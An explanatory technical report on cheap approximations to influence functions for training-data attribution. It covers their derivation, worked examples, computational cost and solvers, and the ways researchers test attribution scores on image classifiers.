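# Cheap approximations to influence functions, and whether they stay reliable from image classification to text

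## Influence functions and why they are expensive

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its contribution to one output of a model, such as a classifier's label for a photograph or a sentence from a language model. The query is the test example or generated text that someone wants to trace back to training examples. Engineers use the scores to look for mislabelled data and to trace a model's statements to the documents it learned from.

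The natural way to measure a training example's influence on a query is to retrain the model without that example and see how the output changes. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every example takes one retraining per example, so a training set of 55,000 handwritten digits, small by current standards, requires training 55,000 models. An influence function estimates the same effect without retraining, using derivatives at the model's existing parameters. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how much a single observation can change an estimate, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For a large neural network, even the estimate takes a lot of computation, so most researchers use scores that reduce the computation by simplifying or omitting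 part of the formula.

### Deriving the formula

A model's p parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to minimize the average loss over the n training examples. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example, and its gradient is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. g(z) is the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and g(q) is the gradient of the loss on the query, both at the trained parameters. The Hessian, H, is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes the curvature around the trained parameters, meaning how fast the slopes change as the parameters move away in each direction.

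Now give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss on z. The minimum shifts by some small amount Δ, and at the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero. The average loss had zero gradient at the old minimum, so after the shift its gradient is roughly HΔ. The extra weight contributes εg(z). It also contributes a change in z's own gradient along the shift, but that is ε times Δ, a product of two small quantities, and the derivation drops it. Setting HΔ + εg(z) to zero gives

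Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g(z)

Removing z from the average amounts to setting ε = −1/n, which moves the parameters by (1/n) H⁻¹ g(z). Multiplying that movement by the slope of the query's loss gives the estimate:

change in the query's loss when z goes ≈ (1/n) · g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The training gradient g(z) measures how strongly z pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a parameter change. The change is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters there would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, and large where the loss is nearly flat. The query's gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in the query's loss.

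The middle factor, the inverse Hessian, can change whether a training example is scored as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and computed scores for a test image of a 7 with and without the inverse Hessian. Without it, every training 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and any two images therefore overlap. With it, many of the harmful images were 7s.

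Papers use different sign conventions for influence. Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to added weight, so their formula has a minus sign and a positive value means the example is harmful. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the same form in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the formula for removing an example, which has no minus sign. This report uses the removal convention from here on, so a positive score means that removing the example would raise the query's loss, and therefore that the example helped. An early application to text, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), gives scores the same meaning by negating the derivative. The factor 1/n is the same for every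 example, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

### A worked example

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, that estimates the mean of the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number x is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)², so training sets θ to the mean, 3. The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, which is −3 for the number 6. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1.

The influence formula predicts that removing 6 shifts the estimate by (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the predicted shift is in the right direction but two thirds of the right size.

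The missing third comes from the term that the derivation dropped. Removing the 6 also removes its curvature, so the remaining loss is flatter and the parameter moves further. A Newton step accounts for this by starting from the trained parameter, computing the gradient and Hessian on the remaining data only, and moving to the minimum of the quadratic with that slope and curvature. Here the remaining gradient is (2 + 1)/3 = 1 and the remaining Hessian is 2/3, so the step is −1 ÷ (2/3) = −1.5, and the estimated parameter is 1.5, exactly the retrained value. One Newton step gives the retrained parameters for any quadratic loss.

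*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) turns this observation into a correction. For linear regression, logistic regression and related models, dividing the influence estimate by 1 − h gives the Newton step for removing one example, where h is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature it supplies. Each of the three numbers has a leverage of 1/3, so the estimate of −1 is divided by 2/3 and becomes −1.5. In an unregularised linear model with p parameters and n examples, the leverages add up to p, so the average leverage is p/n, and the shortfall is negligible only when examples far outnumber parameters. In the paper's tests on film reviews, the plain influence estimates fell further short as the training set shrank towards the number of parameters, while the corrected ones stayed accurate.

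*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), by the same two authors, derives error rates for both methods in logistic regression with normally distributed features. When one example is removed, the average error scales as p/n² for the Newton step and p^1.5/n² for the influence function, up to logarithmic factors. People use the influence function despite its larger error because it can reuse one inverse Hessian for every training example, whereas the Newton step needs a new inverse for each removal.

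The error so far is in the parameter, and a query adds a second error. Suppose the query is a new observation of 1. Its loss at the trained parameter is ½(3 − 1)² = 2, and the slope of the loss there is also 2. The influence function approximates the loss as a straight line with that slope, although the loss is a parabola.

| Method | Estimate after removing 6 | Change in the query's loss, along the slope | Change in the query's loss, exact at that estimate |
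|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Newton step | 1.5 | −3 | −1.875 |
| Retraining | 1.5 | n/a | −1.875 |

The influence score for this pair is −2, close to the true −1.875, but only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. It underestimates how far the parameter moves and overestimates how much that movement changes the loss. The Newton step gives the exact parameter but still predicts a loss of 2 − 3 = −1, which is impossible for a squared error. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) likewise notes in its proof that, for quadratic losses, the Newton estimate's only error comes from treating the loss on the evaluated example as linear.

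### What the derivation assumes

The derivation sets the old gradient to zero, which assumes that training has reached a minimum. It also inverts H, which requires a loss that curves upward in every direction. Because it keeps only first-order terms, the change must be small.

Neural networks usually break the first of these, because practitioners stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. Koh and Liang trained a convolutional network for 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 still lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that if the original model had not finished training, much of the difference after retraining reflects the extra training rather than the missing example.

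They also break the second. A network with more parameters than training examples has many equally good minima. The curvature is zero along the flat directions between them, so H has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the loss also curves downward in some directions, which gives H negative eigenvalues (an eigenvalue is the curvature along one of the matrix's principal directions). Having several minima also makes "the retrained model" ambiguous, since the one that training finds depends on the random starting point. The influence formula describes a small move from the present solution and cannot account for a jump to another.

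The third assumption is more accurate, at least for removing one example among many. In most of the networks that Bae and colleagues examined, the error from the straight-line approximation was at least ten times smaller than the discrepancies from the other sources. It grew sharply as they removed a larger share of the data, because the method predicts the effect of removing a group by adding the predicted changes for each example. In the example with three numbers, adding the predicted changes for removing 2 and 6 gives a mean of about 2.33, but the actual mean is 1, the only number left.

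The formula also requires the loss to have second derivatives, a condition that textbooks state and practitioners tend to ignore. Koh and Liang tried a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner. Straight pieces have no curvature, and the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing training examples until they rounded off the corner. Common neural networks contain units with the same kind of corner. Experiments on neural networks have given conflicting results on whether the estimate tracks retraining despite these problems.

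### Where the cost comes from

For a model with p parameters and n training examples, the Hessian has p² entries. Forming it takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³. Koh and Liang's digit classifier had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries, which an ordinary computer can hold. ResNet-18, a small image network, has 11 million parameters, and its Hessian would fill about 480 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The Hessian of a language model with 7 billion parameters would fill nearly 200 exabytes.

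Computing influence doesn't require the whole matrix, however, because the formula uses H⁻¹ only in the product H⁻¹g(q), an inverse-Hessian-vector product, which is a list of p numbers. Koh and Liang compute this product once for each query, then take its dot product with each training gradient. To find it, they rely on an older result that multiplying the Hessian by any vector v takes about as much computation as a gradient. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, so software can compute it without constructing H.

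That gives multiplication by H, and the problem calls for division. One remedy is the method of conjugate gradients, which recasts the division as a minimisation and solves it step by step, but each step goes through the entire training set. Koh and Liang found a stochastic alternative faster. LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, builds the inverse from a series. For a single number h between 0 and 1, start from 1 and repeatedly replace the current value s by 1 + (1 − h)s. With h = 0.5 the values run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approach 2, which is 1/h. LiSSA does the same with vectors: it starts from v = g(q) and repeats

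s ← v + (I − H)s

where I is the identity matrix. At each repetition it uses the Hessian of one randomly drawn example, or of a small batch, in place of the full H. On the digit classifier Koh and Liang ran 5,000 repetitions ten times over and averaged the results, which gave accurate scores with fewer draws than there were training examples. A single run was noisier but still picked out the most influential images.

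The series does not always converge. It diverges with h = 3, where the values run 1, −1, 3, −5, and with h = −0.5, where they run 1, 2.5, 4.75. So the user has to scale the Hessian down until its largest eigenvalue is safely small, and also has to deal with any negative eigenvalues.

The usual treatment for negative eigenvalues is damping, which replaces H with H + λI and so adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue. If λ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue, the inverse exists. Damping also limits the effect of nearly flat directions. Without it, a curvature of 0.0001 multiplies a gradient by 10,000; with λ = 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for their unfinished network, the factor is about 99. But the damped formula describes how the parameters would move if a penalty tied them to their present values, which changes the result. In the example of the mean, λ = 1 halves the predicted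 shift from −1 to −0.5. Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping helps the solver and reduces the straight-line error but increases the difference caused by the penalty. Deng and colleagues observe that there is no clear ground truth for choosing λ.

The number of steps a large model needs depends on these choices. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, show that LiSSA is stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic problem, so its settings can be chosen from the eigenvalues of the matrix. The scaling factor must stay below 1/(largest eigenvalue + λ), and the number of steps grows as the product of that factor and λ shrinks. Batches that are too small can prevent convergence, and even after convergence they leave a sampling error that more steps do not remove. With λ = 5 and a substitute for the Hessian that has no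 negative eigenvalues, Klochkov and Liu recommend about 150 steps for ResNet-18 and 2,000 for Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their code can run models of that size on a single machine with four data-centre graphics processors. LiSSA's reputation for being impractical is therefore partly due to settings chosen without this analysis, though 2,000 steps per query is still a lot when there are many queries.

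Even with a perfect solver, every candidate training example needs its own gradient, whereas ordinary training needs only the average over a batch. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the second bottleneck for language models, alongside the solver, because the pass over the training data typically has to be repeated for each query. Storing the gradients is hardly practical. One gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so a million documents would need 28 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues shared one pass among dozens of queries and used word overlap to select candidate documents, but they could still search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

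### Where the cost can come down

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to replace the curvature matrix H with a matrix whose simple structure makes it easy to invert. The extreme choice is the identity, which reduces the score to the dot product of the two gradients. Very heavy damping has almost the same effect, since H + λI is then nearly a multiple of the identity.

Reducing the dimension of the gradients reduces the work for both the solver and the pass over the data. Some methods compute gradients for only a few layers. Others use a random projection to compress each gradient from billions of numbers to a few thousand, which makes the gradients practical to store. Both approaches can be combined with a simpler curvature matrix.

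Two training runs on the same data differ in their random starting points and in the order of their batches, and the resulting noise can be larger than a single example's score. The common solution, as Deng and colleagues describe, is to average scores over several independently trained models or over several checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during one run). Averaging reduces this noise, but each additional model or checkpoint requires computing gradients for the whole training set again.

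## How influence scores are tested on image classifiers

Researchers test influence scores mostly on image classifiers, because many of these are quick enough to retrain thousands of times. They often use MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as frog and truck) and ImageNet (1.2 million photographs). Leave-one-out retraining, the linear datamodeling score and removal tests all change the training data, retrain the model and compare the outcome with the scores. Two faster tests skip the retraining and use answers the researcher already knows. In one, the researcher uses the scores to look for deliberately mislabeled images, and in the other, for training images of the same class as the query.

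### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct test measures the leave-one-out effect for a sample of training examples and correlates the measured changes in the query's loss with the predicted ones. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, while Spearman's rank correlation uses only how the measured and predicted changes are ranked. Both range from −1 to 1.

Koh and Liang ran this check on a digit that the model had misclassified. For a logistic regression, they removed the 500 training images with the largest absolute scores, one at a time, and the predicted changes closely matched the measured ones. For their convolutional network, which had only 2,616 parameters and had not finished training, they removed 100 images and found a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between predicted and measured changes.

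Koh and Liang's design made it easier for influence scores to agree with the results of retraining. They used a misclassified image, which has a high loss and usually a large gradient, and tested the training images with the highest scores, which tend to have the largest real effects. To retrain, they continued from the trained parameters for another 30,000 steps without the removed image. This keeps the new model close to the old one, where the influence formula applies.

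In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) extended the check to larger networks. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and a network small enough that they could compute its exact Hessian. When they trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters that adds curvature in every direction, the rank correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay it fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Replacing the exact inverse with LiSSA's approximation made little difference, so the solver caused little of the error. The researchers attribute part of the error to sharper curvature, since the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth.

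For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they picked two test images per network, the one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They removed each of the 40 highest-scoring training images in turn and retrained from the trained parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. These are the rank correlations for networks with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
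|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | n/a | n/a |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The decline from top to bottom is clear, but many of the smaller differences are not. With 40 pairs, a rank correlation below about 0.31 is indistinguishable from zero. Each cell also comes from a single test image, and correlations for the small convolutional network ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the image. The benefit of weight decay is less general than the Iris result suggests, because VGG13 did better on the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image without it (0.73) than with it (0.63).

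Basu and colleagues also tested training images from lower in the ranking, at the 30th percentile of scores, and the correlations dropped sharply. Part of that drop comes from the test itself, because scores at that level are nearly equal and there is little real difference to rank.

On ImageNet the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15, but retraining was an unreliable check there. When Basu and colleagues trained the same model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images, the loss fell by 0.679 on one of the two test images and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of one photograph among 1.2 million. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility still unclear. They re-examined the validation procedures, starting with models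 that meet the formula's convexity assumption.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues explain the disagreement by changing the retraining experiment one step at a time until it becomes the influence estimate. They begin with a model retrained from the original random starting point without the example, and make five changes:

1. Start from the trained parameters instead. The resulting difference is the warm-start gap, which exists because a neural network has many good solutions.
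2. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which is the effect of damping. This gives the proximity gap.
3. Replace the training loss with a similar loss that the trained parameters already minimise, so that the model has no unfinished training to catch up on. This gives the non-convergence gap.
4. Replace the network by a straight-line approximation and the loss by a quadratic one. This gives the linearisation error.
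5. Solve the resulting equations approximately, for instance with LiSSA. This gives the solver error.

They measured each step by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data, and repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen deletions. For logistic regression with a penalty on its parameters, all five differences were tiny. For every neural network they tried, the gaps from the first three changes outweighed the two errors. In a small language model trained for only ten epochs, the largest difference came from unfinished training.

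The model that results from the third change is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Its parameters θ minimise

average over the training data of D(outputs at θ, outputs at θˢ) − (1/n) · loss on z + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ is the trained model's parameters, z is the deleted example and λ is the damping. D is the Bregman divergence, which here means the loss at the new output, minus the loss at the old output, minus the change that the slope at the old output would predict. For half the squared error, this reduces to half the squared distance between the new prediction and the old one. The first term therefore keeps predictions on the training data where they are, the second pushes the model to do worse on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their present values.

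Estimating a mean shows why this can differ so much from retraining. Suppose 100 numbers have a mean of 3, one of them is a 6, and training stops early at an estimate of 2.5. Finishing the training without the 6 gives 294/99, or about 2.97, so the estimate rises by 0.47 even though removing the 6 lowers the mean. Nearly all of that rise comes from the training that remained. The influence function, evaluated at 2.5, predicts a shift of (2.5 − 6)/100 = −0.035, and the PBRF without damping shifts by −0.0354. The influence function therefore closely matches the PBRF, but its prediction has the opposite sign to the change from retraining.

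Bae and colleagues found a similar pattern on a tenth of MNIST, using the change in test loss. These are the rank correlations between influence estimates and three different targets:

| Network | Retrained from the original start | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
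| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions per network, correlations between about −0.45 and 0.45 are indistinguishable from zero, so the first column shows no evidence of agreement. Bae and colleagues got worse results than Koh and Liang or Basu and colleagues, probably in part because they deleted random images, most of which have very little effect, while the other two groups deleted images with high scores. Basu and colleagues reported similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or from the trained parameters, but Bae and colleagues found a substantial gap.

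Bae and colleagues conclude that the PBRF should be an alternative standard for judging influence estimates. They argue that people rarely need the exact result of retraining. Someone looking for mislabelled or influential examples wants to know how an example affects the present model. The PBRF is also precisely defined, so researchers can use it to check whether a better solver or curvature approximation brings an estimate closer to its target.

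Comparing scores with the PBRF works for checking the computation, but it does not help an engineer who plans to delete some data and retrain, because the result then depends on the gaps that the PBRF leaves out. A high correlation with the PBRF is therefore evidence that the formula and its solver work near the current parameters, but it is little evidence about a retrained model. Zhu and Cangelosi describe later methods that follow the steps of the training run as more accurate when many solutions fit the data.

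### Noise from random seeds

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect could fail the leave-one-out test, because training is random. In an invented example, the loss on a query varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting one image changes the average loss by 0.001. The difference between one run with the image and one run without it then has a standard deviation of 0.14, about 140 times the effect. To measure the effect with a standard error of half its size, a researcher would need to average about 80,000 runs with the image and 80,000 without it.

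Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise on two datasets small enough to test every pair of training and test images. One had 150 training images of digits from three classes, and the other had 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each training image, they compared 50 models trained with it to 50 trained without it. Each group of 50 consisted of five late checkpoints from each of ten training runs. They then used a t-test to compute a p-value for every pair. The p-value is low when removing the training image has an effect that is large relative to the noise, and the average would be about 0.5 if removing images had no effect.

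When the runs had different random starting points, the average p-value for leave-one-out retraining was 0.33 on the digits and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. When the runs shared a starting point and differed only in batch order, the averages were 0.025 and 0.49. The starting point is the larger source of noise, and on the digits the typical pair shows a clear effect only when the runs share one. This may help explain Koh and Liang's high correlation, since they retrained from the trained parameters, which removes that source of noise.

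Influence scores were noisier for larger models. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on the digits with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. With batch order as the only source of noise, the average p-value was 0.79 for the transformer, 0.37 for a three-layer convolutional network with about as many trainable parameters, and 0.025 for a two-layer convolutional network.

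The estimates also varied. Influence functions had average p-values close to those of retraining, 0.35 and 0.58. The cosine between gradients was far more stable, with a p-value of 0.003 on the digits. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, because a score should not be much more stable than the effect it estimates. No method's average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects on the digits with random starting points.

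They recommend treating both the effect and the estimate as distributions, and comparing their means and variances instead of single numbers. They also recommend testing methods on pairs of images whose effect is consistent across runs. Such pairs were rare but turned up in most of the experiments. However, finding them requires the repeated retraining that attribution methods are meant to avoid. The experiments also covered only tiny datasets, and a single image in a set of 150 has far more effect on the model than one in 50,000.

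### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from noise. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a standard test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), and also introduced a new attribution method.

Suppose a method gives the n training examples the scores τ₁, …, τₙ for some query. The researcher draws m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, each containing the same fraction α of the examples, and trains a new model on each. Let f(Sⱼ) be the output of the model trained on Sⱼ for the query. The method's prediction for that model is the sum of the scores of the examples it saw:

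g(Sⱼ) = Σ τᵢ, summed over the examples i in Sⱼ

The LDS for the query is Spearman's correlation between the m outputs f(Sⱼ) and the m predictions g(Sⱼ), and the LDS for a test set is the average over its queries. Each prediction is a sum of scores, which matches how influence functions treat groups. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable average, and the same models can be used for every query and attribution method.

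Researchers often use the margin as the output for a classifier. The margin is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. It rises as the model does better, so a helpful example should have a positive score, in line with the removal convention. Researchers who use the loss instead have to reverse its sign.

For example, four training images, A, B, C and D, might have scores of 4, 2, 1 and −2. With α = ½, each subset contains two images, so there are six possible subsets. The margins below are invented.

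| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Retrained margin | Actual rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | 1.9 | 3 | 4 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 0 |
| B, D | 0 | 5 | 0.3 | 5 | 0 |
| C, D | −1 | 6 | −0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83.

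The errors come from the pair A and B, whose margin is lower than their scores predict. That can happen if they are near-copies, so that the second adds little to the first. No other scores could reach an LDS of 1 on these margins. The margin for A and C is higher than for A and B, so C would need a higher score than B. But the margin for B and D is higher than for C and D, so B would need a higher score than C. Whenever examples interact like this, the best possible LDS is below 1.

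The LDS is also unaffected by some errors. Adding 100 to each of the four scores adds 200 to every sum and leaves the ranks unchanged, so a method that wrongly marks D as helpful can get the same LDS as one that marks it as harmful. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number also leaves the LDS unchanged. A high LDS shows that a method ranks subsets well, but not that it correctly predicts the size of a change or even the sign of a single example's effect.

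The subset size also matters. If a training image has one near-copy, about a quarter of random half-size subsets will contain the image without its copy, and there the image may matter a good deal. Deleting it from the full training set may change nothing, because the copy remains. A score can therefore predict the results of training on half the data well and still overstate the leave-one-out effect.

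### Datamodels as a reference

Instead of deriving scores from gradients, a researcher can fit them directly to retrained models. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with a linear regression for each query. Every training example has a weight wᵢ, and the regression chooses the weights that minimise

average over subsets of (sum of the weights in the subset − measured margin)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

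The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on few training images. Without it, the regression overfits. Weights fitted to 300,000 models without the penalty made less accurate predictions for new subsets than weights fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

The 300,000 models were small ResNets trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds to train on one data-centre graphics processor, so training them all took the equivalent of about a week on a machine with eight of these processors. Ilyas and colleagues then tested the predictions on new subsets, training 100 models on each and averaging the results to reduce noise. The predictions and the averages had a Pearson correlation above 0.99. A sum of fixed weights can therefore predict the average result of training a neural network on a random half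 of the data almost perfectly. This is good evidence for the LDS's assumption that contributions add up, at least for CIFAR-10 and subsets of that size.

The weights also predicted the effects of deletions that were not random. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images at a time, choosing them by influence score, by similarity of internal features or by the datamodel's own weights, among other rules. Predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a dataset of satellite images. Datamodels fitted to subsets of other sizes gave better predictions for some kinds of deletion and worse predictions for others.

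Park and colleagues call datamodels an oracle for attribution, but specify that they are optimal in terms of the LDS. This qualification matters because the regression fits almost exactly the quantity that the LDS measures. Datamodels also describe the average model that a training procedure produces, rather than the particular model someone wants to explain. An influence score computed from one model may reflect features of that model that disappear in the average, and the LDS then counts them as errors. Few people have the compute to fit datamodels for a network that takes weeks to train.

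### Why LDS values from different datasets don't compare

The highest attainable LDS differs between datasets, partly because of noise between training runs, so a method that scores 0.4 on one dataset and 0.2 on another isn't necessarily twice as accurate on the first. Suppose a method is equally accurate on two datasets, in that its predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the average output for each subset. This example uses Pearson's correlation because the arithmetic is simple, but Spearman's behaves similarly. On the first dataset, the noise has a quarter of the variance of the differences between subsets, so the correlation with single runs is 0.6 × √(1/1.25), or about 0.54. On the second, the noise has four times the variance of those differences, so the correlation is 0.6 × √(1/5), or about 0.27.

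Averaging several runs per subset raises the ceiling, so two LDS values on the same dataset can differ simply because one research group trained more models. The fraction α, the choice of output, the selection of queries and the amount of duplication among training examples also affect the result. Comparisons between methods are fair when the methods are tested with the same retrained models and queries. Comparisons between datasets require at least an estimate of the ceiling on each, for instance from the agreement between repeated runs on the same subset or from the LDS of a datamodel.

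### Removal tests

A removal test checks only the highest-ranked training examples. The researcher deletes the k training examples with the highest scores for a query, retrains the model, and checks how far the margin falls or whether the model now misclassifies the query. A good method should need fewer deletions than a poor one to produce the same effect.

Ilyas and colleagues used this test to find the smallest set of training images whose removal makes a classifier get a test image wrong on average. They compared datamodel weights with alternatives including influence functions, feature similarity and TracIn, which adds up gradient products over a training run. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on training images, retrained each time, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. They then enlarged the estimated set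 by 20% and retrained to check that the classifier got the image wrong. With datamodel weights, removing fewer than 40 images was enough for a fifth of the test images. With the best alternative, it took more than 600. Retraining confirmed the estimated set for over 90% of the test images with datamodels, and for 60% with the alternatives.

These results show that the low-compute scores missed many of the images that mattered most. Inspecting only their top few matches would not have revealed this. If deleting the k highest-scoring images changes the model's prediction, that is strong evidence for the scores. If the prediction stays the same, the scores may be wrong, or the training set may contain so many similar images that deleting k of them makes no difference. The test does not cover harmful examples or the order of images below the cutoff. It also measures only the effect of deleting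 images, not of mislabelling them. Ilyas and colleagues could flip half of the CIFAR-10 test predictions by mislabelling 35 chosen training images per prediction, far fewer than they had to delete.

### Finding mislabelled images

The mislabel test needs no retraining. The researcher assigns wrong labels to a random share of the training examples, trains a model, and ranks the examples by self-influence, which is the influence of an example on its own loss, (1/n) g(z)ᵀH⁻¹g(z). A mislabelled example tends to rank high, because the model would predict its wrong label much less confidently if it had not trained on it. The result is usually a curve showing what share of the wrong labels a person would find by checking the top 10%, 20% and so on of the ranking.

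Koh and Liang introduced this test of influence functions on email rather than images. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 messages labeled as spam or not spam. Checking messages in order of self-influence repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random. Later work, including the tests of TracIn, applied the same design to image classifiers.

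The training loss is an essential baseline because a mislabelled example usually has a high loss. When estimating a mean, self-influence is the squared gradient divided by n, and the loss is half the squared gradient. Both give the same ranking, so the test could not distinguish an influence function from the loss itself. Self-influence also involves only one example at a time, so a method could find every wrong label and still be poor at linking a query to the training images that influenced its prediction. Random flips may also be easier to find than natural mistakes, since a truck labelled as a frog stands out more than a truck labelled as a car. Park and colleagues warn that results on such side tasks may depend too heavily on the details of the task to be compared across settings.

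### Retrieving images of the same class

The simplest test checks whether the highest-scored training images have the same class as the query. This is reasonable to expect, and results from datamodels partly support it. Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest positive weights tend to belong to images that resemble the query and share its class, and the most negative weights to images that resemble it but belong to other classes.

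But a method can pass this test without measuring influence. It would get full marks if it gave a score of 1 to every training image with the query's label and 0 to the rest. The gradient product in Koh and Liang's comparison of 1s and 7s would also get full marks, even though it missed all the harmful 7s.

The test can also penalise a correct score. Koh and Liang trained the top layer of Inception v3, a large image network, to tell dogs from fish, and some of the most helpful training images for one test fish were dogs. Training only the top layer amounts to logistic regression, for which influence estimates closely match the results of retraining, so the dogs probably did help. They also trained a classifier that compares images by the distance between their pixels. For that model, fish close to the test image were mostly helpful and dogs were mostly harmful. The same influence formula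 would therefore do better on this test with the pixel model than with Inception, although there is no sign that it was less accurate on Inception.

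## Gradient products and similarity baselines

The simplest way to avoid the inverse Hessian is to leave it out and score a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. The same product also comes from estimating how far the query's loss fell at the training steps that used the example. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this estimate in a method called TracIn, which needs no solver and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

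### From one training step to TracIn

Suppose the optimiser uses one training example at a time. At some step it picks the example z and moves the parameters θ against z's gradient, in proportion to the learning rate η:

new θ = θ − η g(z)

For a small step, the query's loss changes by roughly this movement times the slope of the query's loss. The two minus signs cancel, which gives

fall in the query's loss ≈ η · g(q)ᵀ g(z)

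with both gradients taken at the parameters before the step. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on the query. If they point in opposite directions, it raises it. TracIn adds up this product over all the steps that used z. When the optimiser uses batches of b examples, each example in the batch gets 1/b of its product. A positive score means that the example helped, as in the removal convention.

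Each training step is attributed to one example, so the actual decreases in the query's loss at each step add up exactly to its total decrease over training. The linear approximation to these decreases is usually close. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

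In a small worked example, a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both parameters starting at 0. Its loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The query has inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2, so its loss starts at 2. Training takes one step on example A, with inputs (2, 1) and a target of 1, then one step on example B, with inputs (3, −1) and a target of 4.5. Each gradient is the error (prediction minus target) times the inputs.

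| Step | Training gradient | Query gradient | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, −1) | (−2, −2) | 0.60 | 0.555 | 0.95 |
| B | (−12, 4) | (−1.7, −1.7) | 1.36 | 1.04 | 0.45 |

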